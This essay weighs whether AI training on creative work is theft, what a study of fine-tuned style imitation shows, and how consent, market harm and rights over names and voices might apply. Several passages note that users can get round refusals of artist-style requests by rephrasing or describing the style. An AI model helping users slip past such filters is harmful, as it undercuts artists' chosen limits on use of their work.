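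The philosopher Shoemaker denied in 2024 that AI art is theft. As Bozenhard (2026) explains in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, Shoemaker stresses that human artists constantly learn from each other and imitate each other's styles. Shoemaker also argues that image generators contain patterns rather than copies. A right strong enough to stop training would therefore have to work like a patent, which lets its owner forbid almost any use of an invention, and artists would then need licences from everyone who had inspired them. Shoemaker accepts that artists may lose their livelihoods and that this is a matter of justice, but thinks public funding for the arts would help them more than further restrictions on using pictures.

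The claim about copies is too general, since researchers have extracted most of a Harry Potter novel from some language models. A more basic objection is that rules often treat the same act differently at different scales. Governments commonly let people fish with a rod on easy terms but set strict quotas for trawlers. Shoemaker agrees that AI could leave little of the market for human artists. If so, a rule that applied only to machines wouldn't be arbitrary, though it would be justified by harm rather than theft.

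In 2026, James McIntyre looked for a right that would restrict AI training without restricting human learning. One of two arguments Bozenhard describes supposes that creators have patent-like rights over their work. On this view, when a person learns from a book, her freedom of thought outweighs the author's right. A model has no moral status and so no freedom of thought, which leaves the author's right intact. McIntyre ends up doubting that creators have rights this broad. Even if they did, the people who use the software would still have freedom of thought. A linguist who runs a program over a thousand novels to study how dialogue has changed is thinking with the help of a tool, and it's hard to see why using it should take away that freedom.

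McIntyre prefers his other argument, which compares websites with art galleries. A gallery may ban cameras but let visitors look, and a website owner may likewise block programs that collect material for AI but let people read the site. Bozenhard objects that this gives the right to the gallery or the website, not to the artist. A famous painter can make a gallery accept her conditions, but most painters don't have that bargaining power. Many artists depend on Instagram, whose owner, Meta, trains its own models on their public posts. The argument also does little to protect a style, since a visitor who obeys the camera ban can still describe the paintings to an AI later.

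Bozenhard bases his own proposal on "inspirational responsibility", meaning creators' responsibility for how they use other people's work. Readers can praise James Joyce for what he did with Homer's *Odyssey* in *Ulysses*, blame a plagiarist for not naming a source, and ask either writer for reasons. Nobody can sensibly praise or blame a model, or ask it to justify itself. Bozenhard thinks this difference could support limits on AI training that don't restrict human learning, though he admits he has not yet worked out what kind of property right would follow.

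But a camera can't justify itself either, and we respond by holding photographers responsible, not by restricting cameras. Bozenhard anticipates the reply that developers could be responsible for what their models learn, and says that responsibility might then be spread over too many people. That may be true of a model trained on billions of pictures, but a man who types a living illustrator's name into an image generator and sells the result can be held responsible himself, because he knows whose style he wanted and why. The standards that already apply to human imitators should apply to him.

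People in this debate often point out that machines imitate faster and more cheaply than humans do. How much that matters depends on how good the imitations are.

### What readers preferred

Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to answer this with the experiment in which AI models were worse than trained writers at imitating authors before fine-tuning and better after it. The 28 writers and the prompted models received the same instructions, which contained 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed outline of a passage of up to 450 words. The imitated authors included the Nobel laureate Han Kang.

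The researchers then bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised each excerpt, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. They excluded the test passages from the training data. The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees judged the results, though no writer judged their own work.

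General readers judged the AI passages more favorably than the experts did. Even when the models worked from prompts alone, general readers saw no clear difference in style and thought the AI passages were better written. After the models were fine-tuned, both groups preferred the AI passages.

| Readers | Chose the fine-tuned AI as closer to the author's style | Chose the fine-tuned AI as better written |
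|---|---|---|
| Experts | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | 80% | 70% |

The figure of 8.16 for expert readers is a ratio of two odds, so it corresponds to 74% of choices, not eight out of nine. The AI did better than the human imitators on style for 29 of the 30 authors, and authors with few books were about as easy to imitate as authors with many. AI-text detection software flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned passages also shared little wording with the originals, so the models were imitating the authors rather than quoting them.

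The imitations cost only $25 to $276 per author, but that excludes the work of turning raw text into a book that someone would finish reading.

The study shows that a machine can now do what a skilled human imitator does for almost nothing, but not that any author lost a sale. Readers chose between two imitations, and the author's own passage appeared only as a standard for judging style. The outline came from a passage the author had already written, so neither imitator had to come up with the content. A short excerpt also reveals little about whether a whole novel would be coherent.

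Nobody in the study paid for the writing or knew which passages were by a machine. One writer interviewed for *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* believed that people like creative work to have a name attached and wouldn't want a novel credited to AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues leave open whether readers would still prefer the AI passages if they knew their source, and point out that a low price might lead them to choose AI writing anyway. Editors who need to fill a page each week would probably accept it more readily than admirers of Han Kang would.

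### Refusing training doesn't prevent imitation

Withholding consent to training gives a writer limited control over imitation. Even if every developer respected her refusal, a stranger could still paste three of her posts into a chatbot and ask for a fourth. He could also describe her style instead, asking for a self-mocking column that opens with a very long sentence and ends with a question. The model may also have learned her style from younger columnists who picked it up from her and agreed to let developers use their work.

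Refusal still has some value. In the experiment, the expert readers were impressed only by models fine-tuned on an author's books, so an author who could prevent fine-tuning would have prevented the best imitations. But the models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may need less fine-tuning to imitate an author well. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that once one model has learned from an artist's work, developers can train the next on its output instead of the originals.

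Visual artists can defend their work with Glaze, which alters a picture so that a model trained on it learns the wrong style. Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues report that its makers found it effective in 2023. Glaze can't protect pictures that developers collected before the artist used it, and it can't stop someone from describing what the pictures look like.

### Asking when the model is used

Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI propose asking for consent when somebody requests an output, as well as when a developer trains the model. One program would identify any particular person or work mentioned in the request. Another would look these up in a registry of the uses that rights holders allow. If the registry had no entry, the system would refuse, explain why and help the user find a request that was allowed. Rights holders could set time limits, change their minds and receive payment for each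 use.

Their example comes from early 2025, when people used AI to redo vast numbers of images in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company that made *Spirited Away*. Given a request such as "Turn this image into a Ghibli anime style", the system would assume consent for the image, since it belongs to the user, but would check the registry for "Ghibli", since it refers to a particular studio. The studio might have refused altogether, or allowed private pictures but not advertisements.

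This has two advantages over consent to training. The studio would decide about a kind of picture it can imagine, instead of everything a model might ever do. If it changed its mind, the change would take effect with the next request, whereas removing its films from a finished model may be impossible.

But a user who gets a refusal can describe the style instead, by asking for hand-painted anime with soft colours and enormous clouds. Hutiri and colleagues admit that nobody can consent on behalf of a whole genre, that people will try to trick the system, and that famous artists may get most of the benefit. A stricter system could try to recognise the studio's look even when the user doesn't name the studio, but it would also refuse people who wanted something from the wider tradition the studio belongs to. The studio would then in effect own a style. Like any filter, the check works only if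 a company runs the model.

Another problem is whom the registry would ask. Studio Ghibli makes its money from films rather than portraits of people's weddings and dogs, so it probably lost little business to these pictures. Illustrators who draw such portraits to order may have lost some, but the registry would have no reason to consult them. Even within the studio, the company would give or refuse consent for a look that many animators helped create.

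The proposal could control the use of a person's name as a shortcut to their style. This would help, since most people who want a picture for fun will give up after one refusal. Some developers already refuse requests for work in the style of particular artists, but Chakrabarty and colleagues note that rephrasing the request can get round this.

### Competition as a harm

On the harm-based view, imitating a style can be wrong even if no one owns it. Rutkowski and other artists say that interest in their commissioned work fell once AI could imitate them, and three artists who sued the maker of Stable Diffusion alleged that imitations sold online were taking their commissions. Imitation can also damage an artist's reputation. Trolls once edited Sarah Andersen's popular webcomic to contain racist messages, and she had to explain to angry readers that the altered strips weren't hers. Goetze points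 out that better AI imitations would let trolls do this on a larger scale.

Almost everyone would agree that damaging an artist's reputation through deception is a harm. Losing work is harder to classify, because artists seem to have no more right to their customers than a shopkeeper has to customers who leave for a better shop. Defenders of the harm-based view therefore need a reason to treat competition from a machine differently.

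In 2025 the US Copyright Office suggested that training on protected works might infringe copyright if the output "dilutes the market" for works of the same kind, even when no output resembles any particular work. A month later, Judge Vince Chhabria accepted the theory in *Kadrey v. Meta*, although he ruled for Meta. *The New Art Forgers* (Geddes, 2026) describes how the theory unsettles the test of substantial similarity, on which US copyright law has rested since the mid-nineteenth century.

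Under this theory, the AI company is liable because it had to copy books before it could compete with them. Chakrabarty and colleagues observe that if a thousand people read Barbara Cartland and then write romances, they compete with her but don't infringe her copyright. The copying explains why a court can act against the company and not the novelists, but not why the company would harm Cartland more, since a lost sale costs her the same either way.

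A better reason is that imitation used to be slow. A painter who spent five years developing her style could expect some time before others imitated it well, and each imitator could take on only so many commissions. According to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, fine-tuning a model on 20 novels takes three or four hours. If a new style stops earning money within days of its first success, fewer people will be able to afford to develop one, and readers and viewers will lose out too. Competition between people doesn't usually have this effect. The size of the effect is uncertain, because many people already write and paint for very little money.

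The buyers' gains also count. Imagine an illustrator who sells 100 pictures a year at $300 each, and a service that sells 5,000 imitations of her work at $2. If only 30 of the buyers would otherwise have bought from her, she loses $9,000 a year, nearly a third of her income. Most of the buyers would never have paid $300, so counting every imitation as a lost sale would wrongly put her loss at $1.5 million. Those buyers now have a picture they like. The number of imitations is therefore a poor measure of harm, and a few hundred sold to a newspaper's art editor could do more damage than millions made for fun.

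Chhabria asked how much the threat to authors' sales depends on whether developers may copy their books. This is the counterfactual test again, and any one author's books probably make little difference to a general-purpose model. He also thought that well-known authors had little to fear, since their readers look for them by name, but that AI books might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. Chakrabarty and colleagues take their results as evidence against his view of well-known authors. The results show that readers like the imitations, but not that fans would stop looking for the author. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* predicts that the losses will reach far beyond novelists, with AI wholly or partly displacing millions of workers whose output helped to train it.

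The harm-based view applies most clearly when a company fine-tunes a model on one living person's work and sells the output to the same customers, as with the columnist's archive. Chakrabarty and colleagues similarly argue that under US law, fine-tuning on one author's books to emulate them shouldn't count as fair use. They would allow the books in general training data if developers stopped the model from imitating individual authors, except for parody.

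Some objections to imitation have nothing to do with income. The American artist Keith Haring left his *Unfinished Painting* incomplete to represent how AIDS interrupts lives, and he died of the disease in 1990. In late 2023 somebody posted a version that AI had completed. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026) describes the sharp backlash, in which people called it disrespectful to Haring and to others who had died of AIDS. Haring couldn't be asked, but he had made his wishes clear by deliberately leaving the painting unfinished.

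The parity argument holds in this case, because a person who filled in the picture with a brush would have deserved the same criticism. Finishing the picture was offensive in itself. That doesn't mean the law should forbid it, since artists have often made good work by mistreating somebody else's.

### Names and voices

The law is much stricter about names, faces and voices than about style. In the United States, publicity rights prevent people from using someone's likeness commercially without permission, and other countries protect a person's name and image through personality rights. According to Hutiri and colleagues, Denmark is the only country to have changed its copyright law to protect people against AI deepfakes of themselves.

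These rules apply to human imitators too. In the 1980s an advertising agency asked the singer Bette Midler to perform in a Ford commercial. She declined, so it hired one of her former backing singers to sound as much like her as possible. In 1988 a US appeals court decided that Midler could sue, although copyright didn't protect her voice and the agency had a licence for the song. A rule against cloning a singer's voice with AI therefore doesn't need a justification specific to AI.

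Requiring permission makes more sense for a name or a voice than for a style. Renoir could paint like Monet without signing himself Monet, so a rule about signatures would not have restricted him. A name or a famous voice identifies one person, who can usually be found, and using it in an advert suggests that the person took part. There have to be exceptions for critics, biographers and satirists, who can't do their work without naming people, and for singers who happen to sound like someone famous.

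Consent at the point of output also works better here. The Canadian musician Grimes agreed to let people use her voice in AI songs on certain conditions. In the example that Hutiri and colleagues base on those terms, a user could put her voice on a song he had written, but the system would refuse to generate her singing Adele's "Rolling in the Deep". The system can check such requests against the registry because the voice belongs to one person, who has said what she permits.

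The boundary between a voice and a musical style may be harder to draw. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports that the musician Jason Isbell and several others have brought a proposed class action against the AI music company Suno, accusing it of extracting and exploiting musicians' identifying attributes. A song that listeners take for Isbell's own singing uses his voice, but one that only has sad guitars and a story about drinking doesn't, even if the person who requested it was thinking of him.

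People who openly imitate an artist also face a dilemma about using the artist's name. Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues cite research in which creative workers gave up payment in exchange for credit, so an artist might want to be named when someone imitates their style. But a shop that advertises "Rutkowski-style dragons" uses his name to attract customers. The shop could prevent confusion about who drew the pictures by stating that he neither made nor approved them, though it would still profit from his reputation. A private user who types Rutkowski's name into a prompt and shows the resulting dragon to their children does him much less harm.

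In March 2026 the writing software company Grammarly faced objections over its use of named experts. In *An open letter to Grammarly and other plagiarists, thieves and slop merchants*, Ryan (2026) accused the company of disrespecting writers and contributing to the loss of their jobs. She also complained that such companies leave it to the people they harm to stop them.

That complaint is especially strong when a company uses someone's name. A company that attaches an expert's name to a product knows whom to ask for permission, whereas a developer copying the open web can claim not to. A company doesn't need anyone's permission to offer software that gives advice any good magazine editor might give. But if the software gives that advice under a living editor's name, it puts her reputation behind sentences she has never read, and the company needs her permission even if the advice is good.
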